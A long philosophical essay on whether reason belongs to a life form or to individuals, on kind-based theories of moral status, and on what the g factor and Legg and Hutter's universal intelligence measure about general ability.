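Thompson thinks many philosophers are committed to denying that a life form could be rational, even though the possibility may look like a platitude. They treat reasoning as a practice like banking, which a species might lack in one epoch, acquire in the next and later lose. He replies that the human power to learn a language evolved and belongs to the life form, even though particular languages such as Finnish or Old Irish are products of history.

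The claim that human beings in particular have a rational life form has different support. In the lecture *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), Thompson argues against an "exaggerated empiricism" about how people know their own form, and in his discussion of Foot he says that some of this knowledge must come from inside human life. Humans have no inside knowledge of an alien life form, so someone observing the alien envoy would have to find out whether its skills belong to the way its people live or are peculiar to it. A single envoy provides little evidence of which is true.

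Even if the aliens reason, they may not reason as humans do. Thompson reads Foot as allowing different forms of practical reason in different kinds of animal. In one possible species, individuals would use reason only to work out how to get what they already want. In another, as Foot believes is true of humans, they would also act on considerations such as having made a promise. Ignoring a promise would then be a failure of reason in a human but not in a member of the first species. If we judged both species on a single scale of rationality, we would mark some creatures down for failing at something that is not part of their life.

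Matthew Boyle defends a stronger claim in *Essentially Rational Animals* (2012), that reason transforms all the principal powers humans share with other animals rather than simply adding one more. McLear calls this a "transformative" theory, as opposed to an "additive" one. On an additive theory, a human being sees and wants things much as a dog does and can also reason, whereas Boyle holds that human perception and desire differ in kind from a dog's because they belong to a creature that thinks. His theory gives a reason to expect breadth in a rational kind, since reason would enter into everything its members do, but we can't infer from it how good they will be at any of it.

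Boyle also explains how a trait can be essential to a kind and still be missing in a member. In the essay's Portuguese version, *Animais essencialmente racionais* (2016), he separates the question of what kind an individual belongs to from the question of what that kind is like. "She is essentially a human being" answers one, and "human beings are essentially two-footed" answers the other. Modern logicians would be inclined to write the statement about two feet as

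□∀x(Sx → Fx),

which means that, necessarily, everything that is an S is F. But a woman who loses a foot is still a human being, so the formula is false of humans and feet. Boyle concludes that the statement about feet is directly about the kind, and that no formula about individuals can replace it. "Human beings are rational" has the same structure, except that he thinks it describes the general form of human life and not one feature among others. He allows that other species could be rational animals too.

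This tradition may draw the boundary of the rational in the wrong place. Melis and Monsó (2023) argue in *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* that some other animals form beliefs rationally in the relevant sense. Humans could still have a rational form if this is true, but it would undermine any attempt to use reason to set them apart. Aristotle is also difficult to cite in support of the claim that all humans have reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Nature*, he credited some other animals with a form of practical intelligence, and denied that slaves, whom he counted as human, had any power to deliberate.

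### Hull's objection

The philosopher of biology David Hull rejected the idea of a human nature in *On Human Nature* (1986). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument starts from the fact that species evolve only because their members differ. Some human beings lack legs, an internal organ, or the capacity for language, but they are all biologically human. Even if every living human being shared some trait, mutation and recombination could remove it from later generations. A shared trait also wouldn't be enough to make its possessor human, because a creature from another planet might have it too.

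For Hull, an organism is human because of its place in a network of descent and reproduction. A chemical element such as nitrogen could form in a world that had never contained any, but a new member of *Homo sapiens* must have the right connection to earlier ones. On this view, an alien that matched a human being in every organ would still not be human. Hull allowed, however, that an organism built in a laboratory might belong to the species if it had offspring with ordinary humans.

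The biologist Michael Ghiselin had gone further in 1974, and Hull followed him. They argued that a species is an individual, a single thing with a beginning, an end and a location, and that organisms are its parts as cells are parts of a body. *Homo sapiens* is a good candidate, since interbreeding, mutual recognition and communication hold it together. On the Ghiselin–Hull view, intelligence in the species and intelligence in its members would be properties of different individuals. A woman's ability to reason does not mean that her liver can reason. Similarly, if Schull is right that an evolving species is intelligent, it would not follow that any of its organisms are. Nor would intelligent members guarantee an intelligent species, since a species of geniuses might adapt very badly.

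Aristotelians reply that Hull has explained what makes an organism human, whereas "the human being is a rational animal" describes what human life is like. Thompson and Boyle expect exceptions such as Hull's examples of people without legs or language. Thompson accepts that a definition by interbreeding might settle where one life form ends and another begins, but he also uses the word "species" for his own, broader notion. Devitt (2023) opposes Hull on different grounds, defending species essences that are partly intrinsic to organisms. *Biological species*, a survey of the debate, reports that arguments like Hull's made anti-essentialism prominent, though philosophers have more recently applied a revised notion of essence to species.

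The reply works against the argument from variation, but less well against another of Hull's points, that evolutionary biology gives no reason to regard one outcome of development as the normal one. A defender can point out that physiologists describe what a heart does and when it fails without asking how hearts will evolve. But people can agree much more easily on the purpose of a heart than on the place of reason in human life.

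One of Tim Lewens's objections in *Species Natures* (2020) is that nothing seems to settle which of two competing descriptions of a life form is correct. Suppose one observer says that human beings reason about what to do, and another says that they follow custom and reason only when custom fails them. A person who never questions custom is defective on the first description and healthy on the second. If exceptions don't count against either description, a survey of behaviour can't decide between them. Human prehistory adds to the uncertainty, because symbol use and complex tools may have become widespread only tens of thousands of years after *Homo sapiens* appeared. If the capacity for abstract thought also spread late, it is unclear whether the earliest humans had a rational life form that they did not yet express, or a different life form from ours.

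Lewens also accepts, for the sake of argument, that people can't describe living things without appealing to life forms, but proposes that we may still be projecting those forms onto nature. Thompson could answer that if describing a cat as drinking already involves its life form, then anyone who calls the form a projection must explain why the drinking is not one as well. This answer has some force for eating and growing, but less for the claim that reason belongs to the human form, since we can describe a man as drinking milk without deciding whether human beings are essentially rational.

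### Whether a manufactured family could have such a norm

The factory that made the hundred robots in the earlier example presumably had a specification for them. Suppose it states that this model can learn any trade. A unit that can't learn bookkeeping is then faulty, but its fault doesn't make the specification false. So far, the faulty unit is like the cat born blind.

Thompson notices the resemblance but argues that the cases differ. A carburettor is for mixing air and fuel, and a lye bath is for hardening leather, only because people have made such judgments in designing and using them. A technique that nobody has recognised is only a possible technique, whereas many life forms exist that nobody has recognised. The robots' standard likewise depends on the company. If the company rewrites the specification to promise only welding, the unit that can't keep accounts is no longer faulty,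 although nothing in the unit has changed. A blind tiger, however, would still be defective if a zoo changed its description of tigers.

Being designed does not stop a kind from having a norm of its own, though. Thompson imagines that God creates an animal so that there will be plenty of pink fur along the banks of the Monongahela River. God's purpose would not change what the animal's organs are for, and its heart would still beat to circulate its blood. The same reasoning suggests that a manufactured line could have a norm of its own if it had something like a life of its own. If the company were gone and the robots found their own materials, repaired one another and built their successors, one could explain what their parts do by how they keep the robots going, without mentioning the company.

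On Thompson's view, though, a single robot that could do all this might not be enough. He imagines lightning accidentally producing a particle-for-particle copy of him in a swamp. He denies that the copy has thoughts, or is even alive, because it has no life form to determine whether its limbs are healthy arms or deformed legs. He adds that twenty years of existence would not give it one. Many readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory, since the copy would talk, eat and complain like anyone else. If Thompson is right about life forms, a new kind of robot would need some history before it could count as a kind with its own way of living, but he doesn't say how much.

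Manufactured individuals might belong to a broader kind even without such a history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a tradition, strong in Aquinas and dominant in Kant, in which the important kind is rational beings, or persons. Membership depends on acting and believing for reasons, not on descent, so aliens, angels and synthetic agents could all belong, while some human beings would not.

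### From the kind to the individual's moral status

If the life-form view is right, a woman who has never been able to reason and never will be lacks something that belongs to human life. It does not follow that she has the moral status of people who can reason. A defective clock does not tell the time merely because clocks do, so an argument that she has that status needs the further premise that moral status, unlike timekeeping, passes from a kind to its members, including those who cannot reason.

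Such a premise is needed because of an argument about human beings like her, which Peter Singer made widely known in *Animal Liberation* (1975). Philosophers usually call it the argument from marginal cases, though many dislike the name. If full moral status required reason in the individual, human beings who lack reason would have no higher status than animals with similar abilities. Almost everyone believes that these human beings do have full status. So either full status does not require reason in the individual, or almost everyone is wrong. Defenders of animals add that whatever protects these human beings, such as the ability to suffer, protects many animals too.

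The argument depends chiefly on people who have been severely cognitively impaired since birth. A kind-based theory of moral status is meant to protect them without extending the same protection to animals. Infants are an easier case because most of them will reason later, and one might hold that a future capacity counts. People who have lost their reason are also an easier case, because they once had it.

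Carl Cohen offered the best-known theory of this type in a 1986 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that defended experiments on animals. He held that only beings capable of moral judgment can have rights, and that this capacity is not something to test for in one human being after another. Humans are the kind of being that can give or withhold consent, and animals are not. A disabled person therefore keeps the rights that go with the human kind. Cohen's argument has three premises:

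- Rights belong to beings of a kind whose members can make moral judgments.
- The human kind is such a kind, and animal kinds are not.
- The kind that determines an individual's rights is its species.

The life-form view can help support Cohen's claim that humans are a reasoning kind, since he must allow for exceptions. It doesn't support the claim his argument mainly depends on, that a being's rights are determined by its kind.

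T. M. Scanlon gives the kind a different role in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that someone could reasonably reject. The objections that count include at least those of all beings of a kind that is normally capable of attitudes that respond to reasons, such as beliefs and intentions. Scanlon also gives a reason to include human beings who will never have these attitudes. They are born to us, or to others to whom we owe justification, and this relationship is a reason to treat them as people to whom our conduct must be justifiable. This argument is more informative than Cohen's appeal to kind, because it identifies a tie between the individual and the people who have the duties. But it rests on birth and kinship, and does not need a theory of life forms.

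Martha Nussbaum uses a species norm in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) to identify what an individual lacks. A chimpanzee doesn't need language to live a good chimpanzee life. A human child with similar abilities lives among people who talk, and is cut off from much of what makes their lives good. This comparison explains why the child has a claim to education and support that would make no sense for the chimpanzee. It does not show that the child's suffering matters more than the chimpanzee's, and Nussbaum does not treat human parentage as decisive in every case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she sets a threshold below which an organism is not living a human life at all, and places anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the brain, below it.

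Nussbaum also avoids Hull's objection, because she bases the human norm on an ethical judgment about which human capacities matter most, not on biology. The drawback is that the norm can organise moral judgments but can't serve as independent evidence for them. Critics have also complained that a norm for the whole species denies deaf communities, for example, the right to set standards for their own lives.

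In *What's Wrong with Speciesism?* (2016), Shelly Kagan suggests that it may matter morally whether an individual could have been a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being. A man whose brain was deprived of oxygen at birth is not a person in this sense, but unlike a dog, he could have been one. Kagan calls such a man a "modal person" and suggests that he may count for more than an animal with the same abilities, though perhaps for less than an actual person. Species membership usually affects what an individual could have been, but on this view it has no moral weight of its own.

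His proposal has trouble with impairments present from conception. If a different genome would have produced a different child, then a child whose genome prevents reason could never have been a person, so the proposal does not protect that child. Cohen's argument does, because it depends on what human beings are like and not on what this child might have been.

### The objections to kind-based status

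James Rachels argues against the premise that rights go with kinds. In *Created from Animals* (1990) he defends moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on its own characteristics, not on the groups it belongs to. He imagines a chimpanzee that learns to read and speak English, discusses science and literature, and asks to attend university lectures. Rachels thinks it would be absurd to turn this chimpanzee away on the grounds that chimpanzees can't follow lectures, since this one can. By the same reasoning, we can't decide how to treat a human being who lacks an ability just by looking at what other people can do.

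Admission to lectures is a favourable example for Rachels, because lectures are meant to be understood by their audience. Nobody thinks a blind man should have a pilot's licence because human beings can see, and Cohen's view does not require him to think so. He can say that a being's kind determines its protections, such as a right not to be used in experiments, while its individual abilities determine what it is permitted to do. This distinction is reasonable and answers Rachels's example, but it makes the role of reason harder to understand. Being protected from an experiment does not require a man to use reason, and the experiment would affect many animals in some of the same ways, such as by causing them pain.

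A defender of the life-form view has a deeper reply. Thompson holds that what a kind does bears directly on what its members do, because any description of a member as a living thing involves the form of its kind. So when we describe a man as a human being who lacks reason, we are describing him and not just his relatives' abilities. If Thompson is right, Rachels can't separate an individual's characteristics from its kind as cleanly as he needs to. But the reply shows only that the man is missing something, which could justify pity, treatment or extra help. Showing that he has the same moral status as someone who isn't missing it would take another argument, and neither Thompson nor Boyle sets out to supply one.

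Nathan Nobis argues in a 2004 article that Cohen must justify basing rights on the species, because every individual belongs to many kinds. A man who can't reason is a human being, but he is also a mammal, an animal and a sentient being. If individuals gain rights from belonging to a kind that has some members with rights, then chimpanzees gain them too, because some sentient beings have rights and chimpanzees are sentient. If we may choose a narrower kind, the man belongs to the kind of human beings who can't reason, and his rights are in doubt again.

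The metaphysics of life forms is most useful to him here. Boyle argues that "mammal" can't be the basic answer to what something is, since an individual is a mammal only by being a human being, a horse or some other definite sort of mammal. "Human being who can't reason" can't be the basic answer either, because it names a kind together with a defect in one of its members. Thompson likewise thinks that an organism must have a life form, whereas the wider groups of biological classification record history and resemblance. This gives a principled way to pick out one kind from the many, but the principle is about what an individual is, and Nobis can still ask why the same kind should determine what we owe it. Those who follow Kant have an alternative candidate, the kind "person", which has an obvious connection with morality and doesn't include the man.

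In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), Jeff McMahan imagines a chimpanzee that is given a treatment in infancy and grows up with mental powers like those of a human being. Its species has not changed. If moral status depended only on species, killing this animal would be no more serious than killing any other chimpanzee, and few people would accept that. The case counts against the claim that an individual must belong to a reasoning kind to have full moral status.

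A defender of Cohen can give up that claim and keep the rest. On the revised view, an individual has full status if it belongs to a reasoning kind or can itself reason, just as many countries grant citizenship by descent or by naturalisation. The two routes are consistent, but the defender loses the suggestion that reason matters morally because of the kind, since the chimpanzee's reason matters although its kind lacks it. The defender then has to explain why an individual without reason should benefit from the reason of others. Citizenship by descent has practical justifications, such as keeping families together. Scanlon's appeal to our relationship with those born to us is a justification of the same type, and I know of no comparable one in Cohen.

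The chimpanzee is also a problem for the life-form view. Boyle holds that "rational" applies to individuals only through their kind, and the chimpanzee kind is not a rational one. He could deny that this chimpanzee reasons, but that is hard to believe when it argues about novels. He could say that the treatment gave it a new life form, but that form would have one bearer and no history, and Thompson refuses to grant such a form to the creature from the swamp. Or he could allow that an individual sometimes has reason independently of its kind. The last answer is the most plausible, but it weakens the claim that reason belongs first to the kind.

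Suppose next that the treatment spreads until most young chimpanzees receive it. If a reasoning kind is one whose members can normally reason, and "normally" means "usually", then at some point the untreated chimpanzees gain full moral status although nothing about them has changed. Thompson's account avoids this result because it holds that a statement about a life form is not made true by the percentage of members that fit it. But he accepts that life forms change over time, and without a percentage it is hard to say when this one would have changed. Kagan faces the difficulty as soon as the treatment exists, because every newborn chimpanzee could then have become a person. He would have to say that some possibilities are too remote to count.

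The positions also differ on a case involving aliens. Suppose the envoy's people do characteristically reason, but one of them who has never been able to reason arrives on Earth.

| What gives an individual the status that goes with reason | Human who has never reasoned | Ordinary chimpanzee | Chimpanzee with human intelligence | Alien who has never reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own reason | no | no | yes | no |
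| A kind that reasons | yes | no | no | yes |
| Either of these | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Its own reason, or the fact that it could have had it | usually | no, unless a treatment exists | yes | usually |

Rachels would not accept the top row as a full account of morality. He thinks that different characteristics matter for different kinds of treatment, and that the ability to feel pain is enough to make torture wrong. The ability to suffer would still protect the human being and the alien in that row, as well as the chimpanzee.

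The envoy's own moral status is easier to settle than that of the alien who has never reasoned. If individual reason is sufficient, a conversation with the envoy is enough to show that it has moral status, even if it is the only one of its race that can think. On the kind-based view, the other alien's status depends on whether reasoning is a normal part of life for their people, and the conversation can't establish that.

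## The g factor describes differences within a population

Psychologists who study the *g* factor start from the differences between people's test scores, so anything that everyone shares drops out of the calculation. Aristotelian philosophers instead ask what human beings have in common and treat individual differences as exceptions. *Integrating Intra- and Interindividual Phenomena in Psychological Theories* (Borsboom and Haslbeck, 2024) compares the contrast between the two approaches to a reversal of figure and ground. Although *g* stands for general intelligence, it takes further argument to get from evidence for *g* to a general ability inside each person.

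### How psychologists find g

Spearman's evidence for *g* came from his 1904 study of schoolchildren's performance in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and their ability to tell musical pitches apart. Every pair of measures correlated positively. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, classics and French correlated at 0.83, and even classics and pitch discrimination correlated at 0.66. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, note that it appears in many populations and does not depend on the exact nature of the tasks.

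A small example shows how *g* comes out of such correlations. Suppose several thousand people take tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles, with these results:

- Vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.56.
- Vocabulary and shape puzzles correlate at 0.48.
- Arithmetic and shape puzzles correlate at 0.42.

Rescale each test so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 1. In Spearman's model, a person's score on a test is then

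score = λ × g + s,

where g is the person's standing on the common factor (on the same scale), s is everything specific to that test, and λ is the test's loading, meaning how strongly its scores depend on g. If the specific parts are unrelated to g and to one another, two tests correlate only because both depend on g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Writing λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ for the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic and shape puzzles gives

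λ₁λ₂ = 0.56, λ₁λ₃ = 0.48, λ₂λ₃ = 0.42.

Therefore λ₁² = (0.56 × 0.48) / 0.42 = 0.64, so λ₁ = 0.8. Then λ₂ = 0.56 / 0.8 = 0.7 and λ₃ = 0.48 / 0.8 = 0.6.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variance in its scores that *g* accounts for. Here the shares are 64, 49 and 36 per cent, or about half on average. In real test batteries the average is typically 40 to 50 per cent.

The model has three equations and three unknowns, so it fits these correlations whether or not it is true. Adding a fourth test makes it possible to check the model. If the fourth test's loading is 0.5, it should correlate at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30 with the other three. The model usually fails this sort of check on large batteries, because tests with similar content, such as two memory tests, correlate more strongly than their loadings on *g* allow. Most psychologists therefore arrange abilities in a hierarchy, with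 narrow skills at the bottom, broader abilities such as reasoning and memory above them, and *g* at the top.

### A population of identical geniuses

Suppose that every member of an alien race is a genius and that they all get the same high score on each test. A psychologist who tested them would find no *g*, because correlations depend on differences between individuals and these aliens don't differ. (The formula for a correlation would divide by a standard deviation of zero.) If lucky guesses and careless mistakes varied the scores slightly, the correlations would be close to zero and there would still be no *g*. Yet each alien is generally intelligent, because each does well on every kind of task.

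The hundred robots give a similar result if each has learned a different trade. When each robot scores 1 on its own trade and 0 on the others, the scores on any two trades correlate at −1/99, or about −0.01. Nobody would find *g* among these robots, even if every one of them could have learned all hundred trades. But a species of very limited creatures would have a strong *g* if some of them consistently did a little better than the rest across tests.

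An equal improvement for everyone also leaves *g* unchanged. Suppose better schooling adds 20 points to each person's score on all three tests. Everyone can do more, but each person is as far from the new average as they were from the old one, so the correlations, the loadings and each person's standing on *g* stay the same. Something roughly like this happened over the twentieth century, when average performance on intelligence tests rose, though the gains differed from test to test. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect.

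The formula for IQ on most modern tests makes its dependence on other people explicit:

IQ = 100 + 15 × (score − population average) / population standard deviation.

A woman who scores 60 on a test where the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10 has an IQ of 115. If testers compare her with a population whose average is 80, with the same standard deviation, her IQ is 70, although her abilities haven't changed. IQ is undefined among the identical geniuses, because their standard deviation is zero and the formula divides by it.

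*g* is a property of a population that has taken a particular set of tests, and an individual has only a position on it. Researchers have computed similar factors for animals, human groups and AI models, and these also describe differences within the set being compared.

### Whether g is something inside a person

The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa argued in 2004 that *g* evolved as a mechanism for solving new problems. He proposed that ancestors who had *g* were more likely to survive events such as a fire started by lightning or a flooded river that cut them off from their band. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, reply that he mistook a way in which people differ for a mechanism that each person has. A doctor can find a mechanism such as the heart by examining one patient, without knowing how hearts vary in quality. But *g* is a variable, and the only evidence for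 it is the way people differ. If *g* exists, each person has some level of it, but it isn't a part of them as a heart is.

Arthur Jensen, one of the best-known defenders of *g*, accepted much of this. Borsboom and Dolan quote him as saying that psychologists could in theory study intelligence in a single person, but that *g* "could never have been discovered" that way.

Birth weight makes the distinction clearer. Differences in birth weight may help cause differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, statisticians could still infer differences in birth weight from correlations between these later outcomes, just as they infer *g* from test scores. But they would be wrong to conclude that each person has a birth-weight mechanism, because many processes together determine a baby's weight.

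Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, give the example of Einstein answering an IQ test question that asks for the next number in the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He tries a few rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it, remembers Fibonacci, and writes 13. Explaining how he did it involves perception, working memory, long-term memory and insight, but does not require *g*. The statement "Einstein scored higher than John because he is more intelligent" compares two people. Borsboom et al. argue that reading it as a description of what happened in Einstein's head commits the fallacy of division.

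They don't think every comparison between people has this limitation. A man taller than Einstein could reach a higher shelf, and Einstein could reach it too in platform shoes, so height has the same effect whether it differs between two people or changes in one. Intelligence might work like height, but psychologists can't establish that by testing many people once each.

The general form of this problem comes from Peter Molenaar, who published a manifesto in 2004 for a psychology that studies people one at a time. According to MATILDA's *Ergodicity in psychology*, he brought the idea of ergodicity into the field from thermodynamics. A process is ergodic if measuring many individuals once gives the same statistical pattern as measuring one individual many times. Two conditions have to hold:

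- The same statistical model describes every individual (homogeneity).
- Each individual's averages, variances and correlations stay the same over time (stationarity).

People are seldom interchangeable in this way, though the particles of a gas roughly are. Borsboom and Haslbeck use typing to illustrate the difference. Good typists are faster and more accurate than poor ones, but any one typist makes more errors when hurrying. Someone who inferred the effect of hurrying from a comparison between typists would get it backwards. Molenaar and Campbell, in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, conclude that findings about a population rarely apply to its individual members.

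A single factor between people does not necessarily make a single factor within each person likely. Borsboom and colleagues report that Molenaar's group tested this by simulating individuals with different internal structures. One person's scores varied over time along one dimension, another's along two, and so on. When the researchers compared the simulated people at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, even if most of the individuals had some other structure.

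In *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020) had 101 adults aged 20 to 31 practise nine tasks of speed and memory on about a hundred days over six months. They could then see, for each person, whether a good day on one task was usually a good day on the others. The resulting patterns varied from person to person and were very different from the pattern of differences between people. *g* was much less prominent within people than between them.

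This is good evidence against using differences between people to describe how one person's mind is organised. It is weaker evidence that individuals lack a general capacity, because a capacity that stays constant for six months can't cause day-to-day changes in a person's scores. Borsboom and colleagues had made the same point about very stable traits, which might explain why two people differ but leave hardly any pattern in one person's repeated scores.

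### Correlated scores without a common cause

Godfrey Thomson accepted Spearman's correlations but not his explanation of them. He proposed that the mind has many independent elements, which he called bonds, that each test draws on a sample of them, and that two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

His idea can reproduce the three-test example. Suppose that each person has 10,000 bonds, that the strengths of different bonds are unrelated, and that a test score is the total strength of the bonds the test uses. Vocabulary uses 6,400 of them, arithmetic 4,900 and shape puzzles 3,600, each selected at random. Vocabulary and arithmetic will then share about 3,136 bonds, and if all bonds vary equally between people, the correlation between the two tests is

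3,136 / √(6,400 × 4,900) = 0.56.

The same method gives 0.48 and 0.42 for the other two correlations. A psychologist would therefore calculate the same loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, even though these people have thousands of unrelated small abilities and no general one.

Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections that Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised against Thomson. Some very narrow tests have high loadings on *g*, although on Thomson's theory they should use few bonds. Some tests that seem unrelated correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards correlates only modestly with repeating them backwards. Brain damage sometimes destroys one specific ability, whereas the theory implies a general decline. Few psychologists now accept Thomson's theory in its original form.

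Van der Maas and colleagues offer a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities help one another develop. A child with better short-term memory acquires good strategies more easily, and good strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They compare this to differences between lakes. If some lakes had better water, more plants and more kinds of fish than others, the reason could be that the parts of an ecosystem can support one another, so a biologist wouldn't have to look for a single quality behind all three.

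Their model adapts equations that biologists use for populations of interacting species:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is a person's level of ability i, aᵢ is how fast it grows, Kᵢ is the limit it would reach unaided, and Mᵢⱼ is how much ability j helps it. The sum covers all the person's other abilities. Growth stops when

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ,

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus the help it gets from the rest.

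In the simulations, 1,000 imaginary people each developed 16 abilities, whose limits were statistically independent of one another. When abilities gave each other no help, they were uncorrelated. When every M was 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The help also made everyone more able. The average limit was 3, but with fifteen others helping it, each ability typically reached a final level of 12, the solution to x = 3 + 15 × 0.05x.

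No general resource explains why some of these imaginary people did better than others. One had high limits for abilities related to memory, another for language, and a third had no especially low limits. The help between abilities accounted for most of what they could do, but it was the same for everyone. If their limits had also been the same, they would all have reached the same high levels and *g* would have disappeared, as it does among the identical geniuses.

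Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed a third alternative, process overlap theory, in 2016. It resembles Thomson's theory but holds that some processes are used in many more tests than others. A vocabulary test and a shape puzzle call on different specialised processes, but both may also require a person to hold information in mind and ignore distractions. Someone who is weak in these executive processes will do badly on many tests, even if their specialised processes are good. On this theory, *g* summarises the overlap and is not itself a process. The results from Schmiedek and colleagues fit this fairly well, since working memory contributed the largest share of the common variation both between people and within them.

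Correlations between tests can't always show which of these explanations is right. Van der Maas and colleagues point out that some versions of their model imply exactly the same correlations as a model with a common factor.

### The case for something real behind g

Defenders of *g* can agree that it is a variable and still hold that something in each person determines that person's position on it. Jensen thought that *g* reflected differences in the speed, efficiency or capacity of the brain's processes. In support of this view, *g* correlates with brain size, speed of processing and working memory, and genetic differences between people contribute to differences in *g*. Even Schmiedek and colleagues, who do not defend treating *g* as a property of individuals, describe it as a dominant predictor of differences in education, occupational success, health and mortality.

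In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger argued on conceptual grounds that if a variable like *g* causes anything, it must do so within individual people. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, acknowledged that this shows how strong the assumptions behind such models are. Weinberger's argument is hard to reject for genes, which can affect a test score only by affecting somebody's body. Borsboom and Haslbeck agree that a genetic theory of *g* requires at least one such route through the body, but the theory doesn't identify it. The route could be brain volume, the brain's capacity to change with experience, or a very large number of small effects.

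Borsboom and Haslbeck also partly support the defenders, since comparisons between people can be evidence about what happens inside them. Scientists learned that smoking causes cancer largely by comparing different people. Such comparisons rule out theories that could not have produced the observed pattern, but they do not rule out mutualism, which is a problem for the defenders. In the simulated population, any brain measure related to the limits would correlate with *g*. A gene that raised only the limit for memory would slightly affect every test score, because memory helps the other abilities. *g* would also predict success in any job that needed many abilities. Van der Maas and colleagues accept that brain size, processing speed and working memory all matter for intelligence, but note that none is generally accepted as the single cause of *g*.

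Changing individuals' abilities would provide better evidence. If one capacity lies behind the three tests in the earlier example, raising it by one standard deviation in one person should raise her vocabulary score by 0.8 standard deviations, her arithmetic score by 0.7 and her shape-puzzle score by 0.6. In the mutualism model, by contrast, with the values used in the simulation, raising the limit for one ability by 1 unit eventually raises that ability by about 1.14 units and each of the other fifteen by only 0.19. Defenders would also have to show that two people with the same *g* have the same amount of the same capacity, rather than different strengths and weaknesses that happen to balance.

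### Pigeons and chimpanzees

Even if defenders found such a capacity, it might not be what distinguishes human intelligence from that of other species. The LessWrong wiki's entry on general intelligence argues that what separates humans from chimpanzees is a different subject from the variation among humans, and draws an analogy to flight. Someone trying to build the first aircraft should ask how birds stay up at all, rather than measure many pigeons to find a "Fly-Q" that predicts which of them fly faster or turn more tightly. All normal pigeons have wings, so having wings doesn't explain why one flies better than another. Likewise, whatever enables humans to learn so many more subjects than chimpanzees may be present in nearly everyone, in which case it would contribute little or nothing to *g*.

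Kanazawa used a similar example to argue the opposite. He observed that all humans are adapted to walk upright but differ in running speed, and inferred that *g* could likewise measure an adaptation for general intelligence that all humans share. Penke and colleagues (2011), in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated*, reject this inference because, as Borsboom and Dolan argued, *g* concerns only differences between individuals. A table of running times could rank every athlete in a country without showing that humans walk on two legs.

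But the pigeon comparison doesn't show that the two kinds of difference have separate causes. All pigeons have wings, but differences in wing shape could still make some faster than others. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and among humans, brain size correlates with *g*. So brain size may contribute both to the difference between the species and to differences among humans. Finding out would take biological evidence about each, because the cause of one doesn't establish the cause of the other.

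The wiki entry accepts *g* as some evidence for general intelligence, on the grounds that IQ probably wouldn't exist if general intelligence didn't. Thomson's theory and mutualism weaken that argument, because both explain *g* without a single general ability. The entry puts more weight on the range of human achievements, such as landing probes on Mars and proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But no one person is responsible for all of these, as with the achievements Klotz cites, so they don't show how broad a typical person's abilities are. To find out, researchers have to measure the range of tasks one person can do, rather than that person's rank among other people.

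## Measuring how general a single agent is

To measure how broad one agent's abilities are without comparing it with others, researchers have to decide which tasks count and how much each one counts. One proposal is to give every possible environment a weight in advance. Another is to grade tasks by difficulty and check whether the agent solves every task below its difficulty limit.

### A sum over every environment

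Legg and Hutter turned their definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. They call the result universal intelligence and write it as Υ:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

- π is the agent, described by what it would do after any sequence of perceptions.
- μ is an environment that a computer could simulate, such as a maze or a card game. It rewards the agent for doing well, and the rewards never add up to more than 1.
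- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in μ.
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.
- Σ_μ adds up the results for all environments.

The weights have to be unequal because a sum over infinitely many environments can't count them all equally. Hernández-Orallo (2018) gives another reason in *I.G*, a set of working notes. If every possible answer to every problem were equally likely to be right, no method would beat any other on average, so every agent would be equally capable.

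Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses their emphasis on performance in many environments but rejects this justification. The objection is reasonable, since a rule for choosing between hypotheses doesn't obviously determine which environments should matter most in judging an agent. The weights also shrink very fast as complexity increases. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits (about a dozen typed characters), yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100.

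The length of the program that describes an environment depends on the programming language. Suppose an envoy earns the full reward in a maze and nothing in a market, a merchant does the reverse, and they do equally well everywhere else. In a language where the maze takes 5 bits and the market 8, the maze adds 1/32 to the envoy's score and the market adds 1/256 to the merchant's, so the envoy counts as more intelligent. In a language with a short command for trading, the lengths could be 8 and 5, and the merchant would count as more intelligent. Strictly speaking, the choice is between universal Turing machines, idealised computers that can each run any program.

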